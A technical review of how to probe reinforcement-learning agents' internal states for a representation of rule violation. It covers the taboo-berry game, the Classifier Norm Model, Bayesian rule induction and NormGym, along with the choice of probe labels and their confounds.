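# Probing reinforcement-learning agents' internal states for representations of rule violation

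## What is being looked for, and the background needed to look

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software agents by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. When researchers train several such agents in one simulated world and let them take reward from each other, some populations learn to punish particular acts. Probing is a way to examine what a trained network has learned by recording the numbers inside it and testing whether they predict some fact about the world. Probing an agent that punishes rule-breakers could show whether it has an internal variable that stands for "a rule was broken" or for "this agent is due a sanction". Further experiments could show whether that variable causes the punishing.

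In a grid world where berries of many colours grow and one colour is forbidden, agent B eats a forbidden berry. Agent A then fires a beam at B that makes it lose a large amount of reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of agents in a game of this kind in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. In that game, B changes colour in the eyes of the other agents as soon as it eats the berry. Agents gain reward for firing at a player of the new colour and lose reward for firing at anyone else. An observer would naturally describe A as enforcing a taboo, and A may represent B's act as forbidden. But A may equally have learned only that firing at players of a certain colour earns reward, and contain nothing that concerns berries or rules.

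Watching A play the same game for longer will not show whether its firing depends on the telltale colour or on the violation. Let *c* be 1 when a player has the colour and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be 1 when a player has broken the rule and has not yet been punished, and 0 otherwise. Because the game keeps *c* equal to *v* at every step, an agent whose firing depended on *c* would hit the same players, earn the same reward and receive the same corrections in training as one whose firing depended on *v*. If anything, the colour is easier to learn, because it stays on the screen even when the eating happened out of A's sight. The two agents would behave differently only in situations that the game never produces: a player has the colour but ate nothing forbidden, or a player ate the berry and kept its ordinary colour.

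Experimenters can learn more from behaviour by staging such situations. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in communities with hidden, arbitrary rules. They took eight rules that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had followed perfectly, and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never named the habit as the rule, so plain imitation does not explain its success. Other models did worse in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), where a newcomer had to discover a hidden rule of writing before a group would share its reasoning. The newcomer copied the group's unenforced quirks along with the rule, even under an explicit penalty for copying them. The versions that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks, so a compliance score alone would have overrated them.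 Still, staged tests only narrow down which inputs affect a choice, and finding out how the network gets from input to choice requires looking inside it.

### Policies, memory and hidden states

At each time step an agent receives an observation, which in the berry game is an image of part of the grid, and picks an action such as moving, turning or firing. The *policy* is the trained network that turns observations into probabilities over actions, written π(a|o). Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, the sum of all future rewards rₜ, with later rewards counting for less because γ is below 1. No term in that expression refers to a rule. Köster and colleagues stress that their account doesn't need to assume agents can understand the concept of a rule, since an agent complies when violations have come to reduce its reward and punishes when punishing increases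 its reward.

Some facts matter after they have left the screen. If B ate a berry three steps ago and its appearance did not change, A could act on the fact only by remembering it. A recurrent network makes this possible by carrying a set of numbers from one step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used kind. It keeps a memory vector *m* and updates it by the formula

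mₜ = fₜ ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where gₜ is new content computed from the current input, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and fₜ and iₜ are "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1. A forget gate fₜ near 1 preserves the old content, and an input gate iₜ near 0 keeps new content out. A further gate controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network at that step.

A transformer policy instead takes in a window of recent observations, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation for the present step draw on the earlier ones. Each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained a six-layer transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world and then froze it. They could use the residual stream deep in the network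 to predict which subgoal the behaviour was serving, although the records never stated the subgoals.

The *hidden state* is the set of numbers inside the policy at a given moment, including whatever a recurrent network carries from step to step. LSTM textbooks often use the term more narrowly, for one of the network's vectors. A hidden state of, say, 256 numbers is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and a *linear direction* is a list of 256 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how far the state lies along the direction. If the score is high when a violator is in view and low when an innocent agent is, the direction carries information about violation. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns such weights from labelled examples.

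Researchers can also add a direction to a network's hidden state, which is called *steering*. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common method for language models, which derives the direction from the model's activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. Steering with such directions has shifted models' refusals, personalities and expressed uncertainty, but exactly why it works remains unclear. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions, also remains unproven, so a violation variable could exist in a nonlinear form that no linear probe would find.

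### What counts as a norm

Looking for a representation of rule violation requires a definition of a rule that does not depend on any agent's internal states. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, supply part of this definition. They describe social norms as community-based evaluations that designate some behaviour as good and some as bad. People expect any representative member of the community to share these evaluations, so one person's private dislike of an act does not make a norm. Hadfield and Weingast borrow the notion of a classifier from machine learning, with the spam filter as their example, to describe an institution that issues labels such as "lawful" and "unlawful". Köster and colleagues build the same idea into their game. The environment provides a classification scheme that labels every action punishable or not, and the agents carry out an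 enforcement scheme by penalising those who take punishable actions. Medieval Iceland had a similar arrangement, in which a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private persons enforced them.

The other half is the sanctioning. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) calls behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and generic if it holds across a large group of mostly strangers. The theory models people as something like language models and explicitly leaves out reward, so it does not fully apply to reinforcement learning. In the theory, a sanction is any sign of approval or disapproval, and much of its effect comes from informing bystanders. In the games discussed here, *sanction*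 has the narrower meaning of an act by one agent that reduces another agent's reward in response to what that other agent did.

A norm is a classification of acts plus a pattern of sanctioning that follows the classification. A *violation* is an act that the rule in force classes as forbidden, whether or not anyone sees or punishes it. A *sanctioning opportunity* is a moment when one agent can sanction another, for example because the other is in range. *Enforcement* means sanctioning violators more often than non-violators when there is an opportunity to sanction either, so an agent that shoots everybody is not enforcing the rule, even though it punishes many violators. A *mark* is a visible change that the game makes to an agent's appearance, such as B's change of colour.

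Violations also differ from bad outcomes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts a study among the Turkana, an East African people who periodically raid other groups for cattle. Respondents heard about a warrior who had let the raiding party down through either cowardice or lack of skill, and they endorsed sanctions significantly more often for the coward. The researchers could separate violations from bad outcomes because they varied the norm violation in the stories they wrote. In the berry game with a single taboo, the forbidden berry is also the poisonous one, so a variable for "ate something harmful" would look like a variable for "broke the rule".

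At the level of the group, the colour detector already meets the definition. The mark makes the community's classification public, and an Icelander who acted on the lawspeaker's word was enforcing the law, however much of its content he understood. This is why Köster and colleagues can study norms without asking what their agents represent. The argument is weaker for a single agent, because the Icelander would also have recognised an offence he saw himself before anyone had pronounced on it. Whether A has any comparable ability is an empirical question, and the other player's colour makes it harder to answer.

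### Three claims of rising strength

"The agent represents rule violation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest is often mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

The weakest claim is that violation is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state on data not used in training. Someone who could read only A's internal numbers could then tell whether the player in front of A had broken the rule. A probe that does no better than guessing counts against this claim, at least for linear probes. But a probe can easily succeed. In a game with marks, any network that tracks the other player's colour will yield an accurate "violation" probe, because colour and violation coincide. Decodability becomes interesting only when the probe still succeeds in cases where colour and violation differ.

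A stronger claim is that the policy *uses* the variable. If so, erasing it from A's hidden state during play should stop A from picking out violators while leaving its movement, foraging and aim intact, and artificially raising it should make A fire at agents that have not broken the rule. The claim fails if enforcement continues unchanged after the erasure, or if disturbing the network in a random direction has as large an effect. This is worth testing separately because a network can hold information that a probe can read but that has little to do with what the network does next. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports experiments on how the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resolves conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases was poor at changing the model's behaviour, and adding it caused refusals and repetition. Averaging the directions of several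 probes gave effective control.

The strongest claim is that the variable *works as a rule*, meaning that it follows changes in what is forbidden. If the taboo moves from red berries to blue ones, A's violation variable should start rising for players who eat blue and stop rising for players who eat red. A variable that keeps responding to red-eaters represents red-eating, even if it reliably drove punishment under the old rule. In a related formal test from Leibo and colleagues, an actor is "convention sensitive" if replacing the precedents in its memory with different ones makes the new behaviour more likely. In the graded version, the likelihood rises steadily with the share of precedents replaced.

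This test is fair under two conditions. First, A must have some way to learn that the rule has changed, such as seeing whom the others now punish. Otherwise, failure shows only that A lacked that information. Second, the marks must not switch to the agents that break the new rule. If blue-eaters change colour under the new rule as red-eaters did under the old one, a detector that responds only to colour will pass perfectly.

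Behavioural evidence gives little reason to expect simple agents to pass. Li and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on each of their rules. On rules about which places an agent may enter, the better of two versions finished its task without a violation in 44.4% of test episodes on a familiar layout, but in only 8.3% when the same rule applied on a new one. The drop suggests that the agent had learned which squares to avoid, although small networks' general trouble with unfamiliar maps could explain part of it. Even the strongest language model in the study, Claude Opus 5, reached only 55.3% on familiar layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 44.0% to 90.7% once the experimenters told it the rule, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what was forbidden. These figures measure compliance, and the agents tested could not punish anyone.

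### How much direct evidence exists

Very little work has examined the internal states of agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) called interpretability "anecdotal" in the field. Most of the work they cited measured each agent's contribution to a team or distilled policies into simpler models, and they recommended trying linear probes and steering. More than a year later, *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) described methods that trace an agent's action to features of its observation as typically limited to single decisions. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have probed a population of trained sanctioning agents for a representation of violation, let alone removed that representation and measured the effect on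 enforcement.

The closest work probes agents for other facts about their companions. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), a linear read-out from an agent's first hidden layer predicted with 50–70% accuracy which landmark another agent would end up at. The second hidden layer did worse, perhaps because it was closer to the agent's own choice of action. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) is closer still to what a violation study would need. It paired recurrent agents with 46 partners who worked at different speeds, and trained linear probes to recover those speeds from the agents' hidden states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, as expected. When an agent could not influence what its partner did, its hidden states held significantly less information about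 the partner, even less than those of an agent that had only ever met one partner.

That result matters for the berry game, where a player's colour shows its status. If agents model others only where it helps them earn reward, they have little incentive in this game to represent what a player ate. A null result would therefore more likely reflect the game's design than a limit on what such agents can learn.

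*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for predictions about surrounding vehicles as well as for the car's own plan. The best model for showing that an agent uses the information a probe decodes is a study of a single agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find plans in a puzzle-playing agent, then used the probes' directions to change the agent's behavior.

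Studies on more closely related subjects tend to use less similar methods. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) studies agents that punish, but each agent has a built-in classifier that predicts the group's disapproval, and receives a bonus for punishing in line with that prediction. Köster and colleagues' agents would have to learn any such variable from reward alone. Even the built-in classifier acts through the reward, so its presence does not show what the policy network contains. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reports separate directions for rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning in a language model. Steering along one of them moved the model's answers about 2.3 times as far as steering along random directions. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steers language-model agents in bargaining games. Both studies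 use models already trained on a great deal of human writing about rules and fairness, whereas the agents in the berry game learn only from pixels and reward.

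## Choosing a game and an agent in which a violation is defined

A probe learns from labelled examples, so the experimenter must label each step of play with whether someone has broken the rule and, if so, who. A simulated game can supply these labels exactly if its code or records contain the rule. The choice of game also determines what the agents can observe and what they earn by punishing, and therefore what is useful for them to represent.

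### The taboo-berry game

Köster and colleagues described the game from the opening example in a 2020 preprint. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports the same experiment with further tests of single agents. The world is a grid of 33 by 12 squares. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has 8 players, drawn from a population of 12 agents that each have their own network and random starting weights. Because the agents don't share weights, a direction in one agent's hidden state doesn't have the same meaning in another's, so each agent needs its own probe.

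Berries come in 24 types, each with a colour that stays the same in every episode. An agent eats a berry by moving onto its square, which earns 4 points. Berries regrow quickly, so agents have little reason to fight over them. One type is poisonous. The poison takes effect after 100 steps, and each berry the agent eats from then on earns 1 point instead of 4. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries, and populations without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous type.

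Each population trains under one of three conditions. With no rules, agents are never marked. Under the "important rule", eating the poisonous berry marks the eater. Under the "silly rule", eating a second, harmless berry also marks the eater. The silly rule is the most useful condition for a probing study because its forbidden but harmless berry lets the experimenter check whether a variable tracks what is forbidden or what is poisonous. The populations without rules provide the reverse case, a berry that is poisonous but permitted.

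Hitting a player with the beam costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. If the target carries a mark, the game also pays the shooter 35, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark. Suppose the shooter believes with probability *p* that its target is marked. A hit then brings on average

15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 20

points, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. With the mark in plain view, *p* is almost always near 0 or 1, and the agent hardly needs to weigh evidence. A similar sum applies to the eater of the harmless taboo berry, who gains 4 points and risks 35. If no other berry is at stake, eating it pays only while the chance of being hit stays below 4/35, about 11%.

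The network is small enough to examine in full. Each agent observes a window of 15 by 15 pixels centred on itself, with each object occupying one pixel. A convolutional layer with six channels processes the image, followed by two layers of 64 units, an LSTM of 128 units, and two linear outputs. One output gives the probabilities of the actions, and the other estimates the value of the current state, meaning the reward still to come. The convolutional filters cover one pixel each, so the first layer can only re-express the colour of each square. A probe that identifies violators at that layer is therefore detecting the mark on them. Only the LSTM can retain information about an event after it has left the window.

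The learners receive play in 100-step segments, so the gradients that train the LSTM what to remember do not reach back over longer gaps. The agents also minimise an auxiliary loss called contrastive predictive coding, which trains the LSTM's state to carry information that identifies later moments in the episode. This loss can lead the network to store facts about its surroundings whether or not they help it choose an action, so a probe could decode facts that the policy does not use.

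### What an enforcer and a violator can know

Other players can see the mark, but the player who carries it cannot. An enforcer can therefore copy its "violation" signal directly from the pixels, while a violator could know its own status only by remembering that it ate a forbidden berry and has not been hit since. Remembering would be useful because, until it is punished, a violator risks losing 35 points whenever another agent comes near. It could avoid other agents, and its value estimate would be more accurate if it included that risk. Nobody has tested whether these agents avoid others after a violation or include the risk in their value estimates.

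In their 2022 tests, Köster and colleagues took agents from various stages of training and placed each in a room containing only a berry or another player. They then counted the steps, up to 30, until the agent ate the berry or fired at the player. They called these tests "probes", but recorded only behaviour, not hidden states. Agents trained with rules learned to fire at a marked player, and learned this faster if they had trained with two taboos. In the tests with a marked player, the room had no berries and the agent had seen nobody eat one, so the mark is enough to trigger punishment. The tests did not cover the case where an agent sees another player eat the forbidden berry but no mark appears.

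Köster and colleagues' explanation of their main result is consistent with a simple colour detector. They say that enforcement skills transfer from one rule to another because agents chase and aim at the violator, whatever the forbidden act was. An extra taboo therefore gives agents more practice at punishing, even when it forbids something harmless. To comply, however, an agent must learn which berries to leave alone. In the empty room, agents from the two-taboo condition avoided both the poisonous pink berry and the harmless teal one, so their networks must distinguish those colours from the permitted ones, at least as things to avoid. An experimenter who looks only at moments of punishment may miss the part of the network most closely tied to the content of the rule.

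### The Classifier Norm Model

Unlike Köster and colleagues, who wrote the rule into the game, Vinitsky and colleagues let the rule emerge from punishment in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. No act in their games is forbidden at the outset, and an act counts as a transgression only if the group has tended to punish acts like it. Their agent, the Classifier Norm Model, combines a reinforcement-learning policy with a separate network that learns what the group punishes.

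The process starts with a shared record of sanctioning opportunities. The game logs one whenever an agent has its beam ready and another agent is in range. Each entry contains *c*, the image the first agent saw, and *z*, which is 1 if that agent then "zapped" the other and 0 if it did not. Every agent receives the whole group's entries, including those for events it did not see.

Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier Ψ, which takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the *M* opportunities in the record:

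L = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

This loss is small when the classifier gives high numbers to images that preceded a zap and low numbers to the rest, and it grows steeply for confident mistakes. A prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum if a zap followed and 2.3 if none did.

Each update draws 32 zaps and 1,024 opportunities that passed without one, and averages the two sets separately, so they carry equal weight. The best possible classifier under this weighting returns *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₀), where *f*₁ is the share of all zaps that occur in context *c* and *f*₀ is the share of all non-zaps that occur there. Suppose, for illustration, that a context accounts for 10% of zaps and 2% of non-zaps. Its score is 0.83, yet if only 3% of all opportunities end in a zap, an agent in that context is zapped only about 13% of the time. A score above 0.5 therefore means that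 the context is more typical of zaps than of non-zaps, even if the group usually doesn't punish what the image shows.

The classifier influences the policy by two routes. One is an extra reward, or pseudoreward, which depends on whether the agent zaps in agreement with its classifier:

- +α if it zaps and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap

An agent thus gains by joining in the group's punishment and loses by punishing when the group would not, but it loses nothing by letting an offender go. The classifier also affects the policy through a direct input. The agent rounds the classifier's output to 0 or 1 and appends this bit to the 64 numbers that enter the policy's 128-unit LSTM. The classifier and the policy share no layers, and a stop-gradient operation keeps the policy's training from altering the classifier. The experimenter therefore knows exactly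 where a variable for "the group would punish this" enters the policy, and can override it to test other methods.

Finally, the experimenters freeze the classifier partway through training by setting its learning rate to zero. The paper's list of settings gives the freeze point as 100 million steps in the first game and 50 million in the second, but the main text gives 50 million for the first game too. Without the freeze, the group's total reward in the second game rose early and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suggest that once punishment has suppressed an act, the classifier stops receiving examples of it and stops recognizing it as forbidden. Freezing also prevents the classifier from learning a new rule. To test the strongest claim about representation, that the variable follows a change in the rule, an experimenter must therefore unfreeze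 the classifier or look for adaptation elsewhere in the policy.

### Two games in which agents also zap for food

Vinitsky and colleagues took their two environments from the suite of games introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field with 384 sites for red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the field has a single colour. Half of the agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Agents can replant a berry in another colour, but planting takes time that they could spend eating. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and the agents must concentrate on one of two kinds of pollution. The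 original Clean Up (Hughes and colleagues, 2018), also in the suite, has one kind of pollution, and the only problem is who does the cleaning.

Both games mark agents visibly in two ways. An agent's body takes the colour of the last berry it planted or the last pollution it cleaned, and turns grey once it has eaten for a while without working, so grey usually indicates a free-rider. When another agent zaps it, it freezes for 25 steps and receives a separate mark. A second zap within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Otherwise, the mark fades.

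This mark means almost the opposite of the one in the taboo-berry game. The taboo-berry mark appears when a player breaks the rule and disappears when somebody punishes that player, so it shows that a sanction is due. In Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up, the mark appears when a player is zapped for any reason, so it shows that a sanction has just occurred. A probe trained to detect marked players would therefore find unpunished offenders in the taboo-berry game and recently zapped players in the other two.

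The reason for a zap is often unclear, because agents also zap rivals to get at berries or apples. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the classifier quickly reached a high balanced accuracy from a single frame, and inferred that the early pattern of zapping must be simple. They guessed that agents either "zap agents of a particular color" or zap anyone who might compete with them for a visible berry. If the second guess is right, the classifier's bit partly represents "this agent is in my way". The pseudorewards do not rule this out. In Allelopathic Harvest, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, both less than the value of any berry, so an agent gains overall from zapping against its classifier whenever that wins it a berry it would otherwise have lost. In Clean Up, α is 1 and β is 2, while an apple is worth 1, so competitive zapping is less likely to bring a net gain.

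One advantage of these games over the taboo-berry game is that different populations can develop different conventions. In Allelopathic Harvest, separate populations settled on different colours, some even on blue, which no agent prefers. Planting green undermines the convention in a red population and supports it in a green one, though the berries, map and payoffs are identical. An experimenter could compare such populations to find out whether an agent's internal variable depends on the local rule or on a particular colour. Melting Pot's "visitor" scenarios already provide a suitable behavioural test, in which a few agents join a population with its own conventions and must adapt without further training.

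### Explicit rules and unfamiliar rules

Probing is unnecessary if an agent's designers explicitly represent its beliefs about rules as probabilities. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built such agents for norm-augmented Markov games, in which a norm is a function that takes the history of an agent's situations and actions and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. The agents consider 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering squares with apples in another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is polluted.

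An agent updates its belief in each rule separately by Bayes' theorem. It assumes that others act for their own benefit within the rules, so an agent that passes up an easy gain provides evidence for a prohibition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passer-by would leave some apples alone with probability 0.8 if a rule protected them and 0.2 otherwise. Each time the observing agent sees someone leave the apples, the odds in favour of the rule are multiplied by four. If its belief starts at 5%, it reaches 93% after four such observations and 98% after five. Each time it sees someone take the apples, the odds are divided by four.

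In one experiment, a newcomer joined three agents that followed five rules, and it learned most of them within 300 steps. By the end it had accepted 83% of the active rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were active. Some of the rules it wrongly accepted covered situations that never arose. For example, it accepted a ban on moving when more than 55% of the river was polluted, but regular cleaning kept pollution from getting that high.

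Oldenburg and Tan's experiments included no sanctions, and their agents comply because they were designed to incur an internal penalty for breaking rules they believe in. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a violation variable drives punishment. Oldenburg and Tan's method could still improve the labels in a probing study. When a game's rule is uncertain, an agent can only represent what its observations support, so the estimate of a Bayesian observer given the same observations would be a fairer target for the probe than the true rule.

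NormGym, the 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, is better suited to testing new rules. Its 50 hidden rules fall into four families: where an agent may go, how or when it may move, how it must queue, and how agents share doors, seats and space. One rule requires agents to leave by the left door, another forbids it, and a third reserves that door for one of three social groups. The environment checks every move by every agent against a formal condition, so an experimenter gets exact labels for the same act under different rules. An agent that breaks a rule gets a red X for one step and loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal.

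However, the environment imposes the penalty. The other agents follow scripts, and the newcomer under test cannot punish anyone. A study of enforcement would have to add a sanctioning action and train a population to use it. The results for small networks suggest that this would be difficult. Li and colleagues trained a small deep Q-network on each rule. This type of network learns to estimate the value of each action, and its input here includes the violation markers. Across all 50 rules on the familiar layout, the two versions finished their task without a violation in 8.0% and 12.7% of episodes. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks scored 98% or more on the task. With the penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait. A probe of such a network might well find a variable for danger, but the network can avoid danger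 by standing still, which requires little knowledge of the rule.

Another of their experiments shows that an agent may be able to recognise violations without using that ability to avoid them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that processes images and text, to judge whether another agent's proposed move would break the hidden rule, without showing it the sanction that followed. On rules that the model had not met in training, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9% (chance is 50%). In the full game, the same model never completed its task without a violation. Poor navigation explains part of that failure, since the model completed no more of its task than it had before the training. A version trained on both judging and acting completed the task without a violation 13.7% of the time.

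In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents do sanction one another. The agents are language models that compete for reward, read the norms in their prompts, and can report each other. An oracle labels whether each agent's transcript contains a violation, independently of what the agents report. But the prompt states the rule in words, so a probe could succeed by detecting that text. In the simplest version, any report removes the reported agent from the game. Because one agent's gain is another's loss, reporting an innocent rival can benefit an agent as much as reporting a guilty one.

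### Four criteria

| Setting | What reveals a violation to others | Who supplies the rule | What punishing brings | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo-berry game | A mark that the violator cannot see | The game | +15 for a marked target, −20 for any other | None yet |
| Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up, with the Classifier Norm Model | Body colour, which shows recent work | The group's own zapping | A pseudoreward, and sometimes food | The classifier's bit |
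| Bayesian rule induction | The act itself, in full view | Experienced agents, or the learners themselves | No punishing in the experiments | Explicit probabilities, but no policy network to probe |
| NormGym | A red X for one step | The environment | The newcomer cannot punish | None for enforcement |

The first decision is who can see the violation. An experimenter could give enforcers a reason to represent the violation itself by keeping the payoffs of the taboo-berry game but hiding the mark. An enforcer would then have to be within seven squares when the berry disappeared, remember which player ate it, and be more than 57% sure before firing. Agents might never learn to punish under these conditions, since even with the mark displayed, the populations trained for hundreds of millions of steps.

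When the game supplies the rule, every label is exact and the experimenter can change the rule at will. Labels are less trustworthy when the rule emerges from the group's behaviour, because the experimenter has to choose whether to base them on what the classifier predicts, what the group currently punishes, or what would disturb the prevailing convention. These criteria can give different labels, because the agents' behaviour may keep changing after the classifier is frozen.

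Whether a game rewards sanctioning, and for what, affects how to interpret every zap. In the taboo-berry game, a player who zaps an unmarked player always loses 20 points, so such a zap is a mistake or a leftover of exploration. In a game where zapping also wins food, zapping an unmarked player may be a good move that has nothing to do with norms, and a variable that drives zapping need not concern violations. The taboo-berry game is clearly better on this criterion, but its violations become rare as agents learn to comply, so a study may need to use agents saved partway through training.

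Finally, a study needs a positive control, an agent built to contain the variable. Without one, a failed probe could mean that the agent lacks the variable or that the method cannot find it. The Classifier Norm Model provides such an agent for its own games. For the taboo-berry game, an experimenter could use the same design to train another population whose LSTMs receive one extra input, set to 1 whenever the nearest player in view has broken the rule and gone unpunished.

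## Separating a violation from the things that occur with it

The extra input for the taboo-berry control agent drops from 1 to 0 when somebody punishes the violator. An experimenter more interested in guilt than in outstanding punishment would keep it at 1 until the episode ends. Either input could be called "violation", and the labels used to train a probe are ambiguous in the same way. The experimenter therefore has to define the label as an exact condition on the game's records, then find situations in which that condition differs in value from the conditions that usually occur with it.

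Those situations matter because a probe will use any correlate of its label that is easy to read. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes that predicted the value of a position in a box-pushing puzzle. The probes probably relied on the number of squares the agent had yet to step on, which almost fully determines the value.

### Candidate labels for the same player

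Suppose that B eats a forbidden berry and A later hits B. A also hits C, who has eaten nothing forbidden. Five labels for the player in question take these values:

| Moment | Has eaten a forbidden berry | Carries the mark | Profitable to hit | A is about to strike | Somebody struck it recently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has just eaten, A is far away | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A is about to fire at B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
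| A has just hit B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 steps later, B has complied since | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is about to fire at C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A has just hit C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The label for a past violation and the label for the mark agree until the agent is hit, then differ for the rest of the episode. If B eats at step 100 and A hits it at step 110, the labels differ for the remaining 890 steps. The choice of label matters more in populations that punish faster, because the labels differ for longer.

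In every row, hitting a player is profitable exactly when that player is marked, so ordinary play cannot separate the mark from the profit if profit means only the reward for a hit. It can separate them once profit also accounts for the time a chase takes. Köster and colleagues point out that an agent gives up foraging time to aim and fire. A net gain of 15 points equals just under four ordinary berries, so a marked player at the edge of the window may not be worth pursuing. An agent that has eaten poison earns only 1 point per berry, so it could give up nearly fifteen berries and still come out ahead. Whether a target is worth pursuing therefore depends partly on the enforcer's own condition, which is unrelated to what the target did.

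A label for the coming strike needs a time horizon. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky and colleagues use the action at the next step. Their label records sanctions rather than violations, so an offender whom nobody zaps counts as an "approval event". One step is also too short for an agent that has turned towards a violator but still needs four steps to reach it. Labels for several horizons, such as 1, 5 and 20 steps, would cover such chases. Because these labels depend on what the probed agent does, they change as it trains. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* dealt with the same problem by collecting separate data for each saved version of the agent.

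In the taboo-berry game, a hit removes the mark, so recent strikes cause little confusion. In Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up, the mark records a recent zap, and the main sign of conduct is body colour, which is unreliable. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that eats a berry turns grey with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of the field that has the dominant colour. When *m* is 0.8, an agent that eats three berries without planting any keeps its colour with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Vinitsky and colleagues introduced this rule because agents had learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking like free-riders. In Clean Up, an agent turns grey only on eating its 21st apple in a row. The label for free-riding should therefore come from the game's log of planting, cleaning and eating, and colour should be a separate label.

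A probe could also find violators by detecting unfamiliarity. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is probably very simple: people feel good when they see familiar behaviour, feel bad when they see unfamiliar behaviour, and treat the actor accordingly. Nothing in the taboo-berry game gives agents such feelings, but marked players are rare in a population that mostly complies, and a network may register that rarity for reasons unrelated to punishment.

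### Which label means "due a sanction"

In the taboo-berry game, "carries the mark" comes closest to "is due a sanction", but only because anyone may punish, one hit ends the liability, and the liability does not lapse with time. Rules about how to enforce other rules are called metanorms, and according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, they vary substantially across human societies.

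If the metanorm allowed repeated punishment for one offence, "has eaten a forbidden berry" would be the better label. If only eyewitnesses could punish, the label would have to differ between enforcers. A community might also count a failure to punish as an offence. Köster and colleagues conjecture that if the game marked agents who failed to punish a taboo-eater, others would learn to punish those agents too. The label would then have to cover players who had eaten nothing forbidden.

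Calling a variable "deserved sanction" is a claim about the agent that implies three predictions. The variable should fall when A sees a third player hit B, even though B's past is unchanged. It should stay high when B is too far away to be worth chasing. It should not rise for a player who is profitable to hit for some reason other than a violation. A probe trained on the mark in ordinary play cannot test the last prediction, so its output could equally well be described as "player that is profitable to hit".

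The same care applies to language-model agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the oracle that labels violations is itself a language model, which returns 1 for a clear violation, 0 for no violation and 0.5 for an uncertain case. It will make some errors, and the experimenter has to decide whether to drop the uncertain cases.

### How well a coming strike imitates a violation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has 1,000 sanctioning opportunities, 100 of them with unpunished violators:

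| | A strikes | A does not strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Others | 20 | 880 | 900 |

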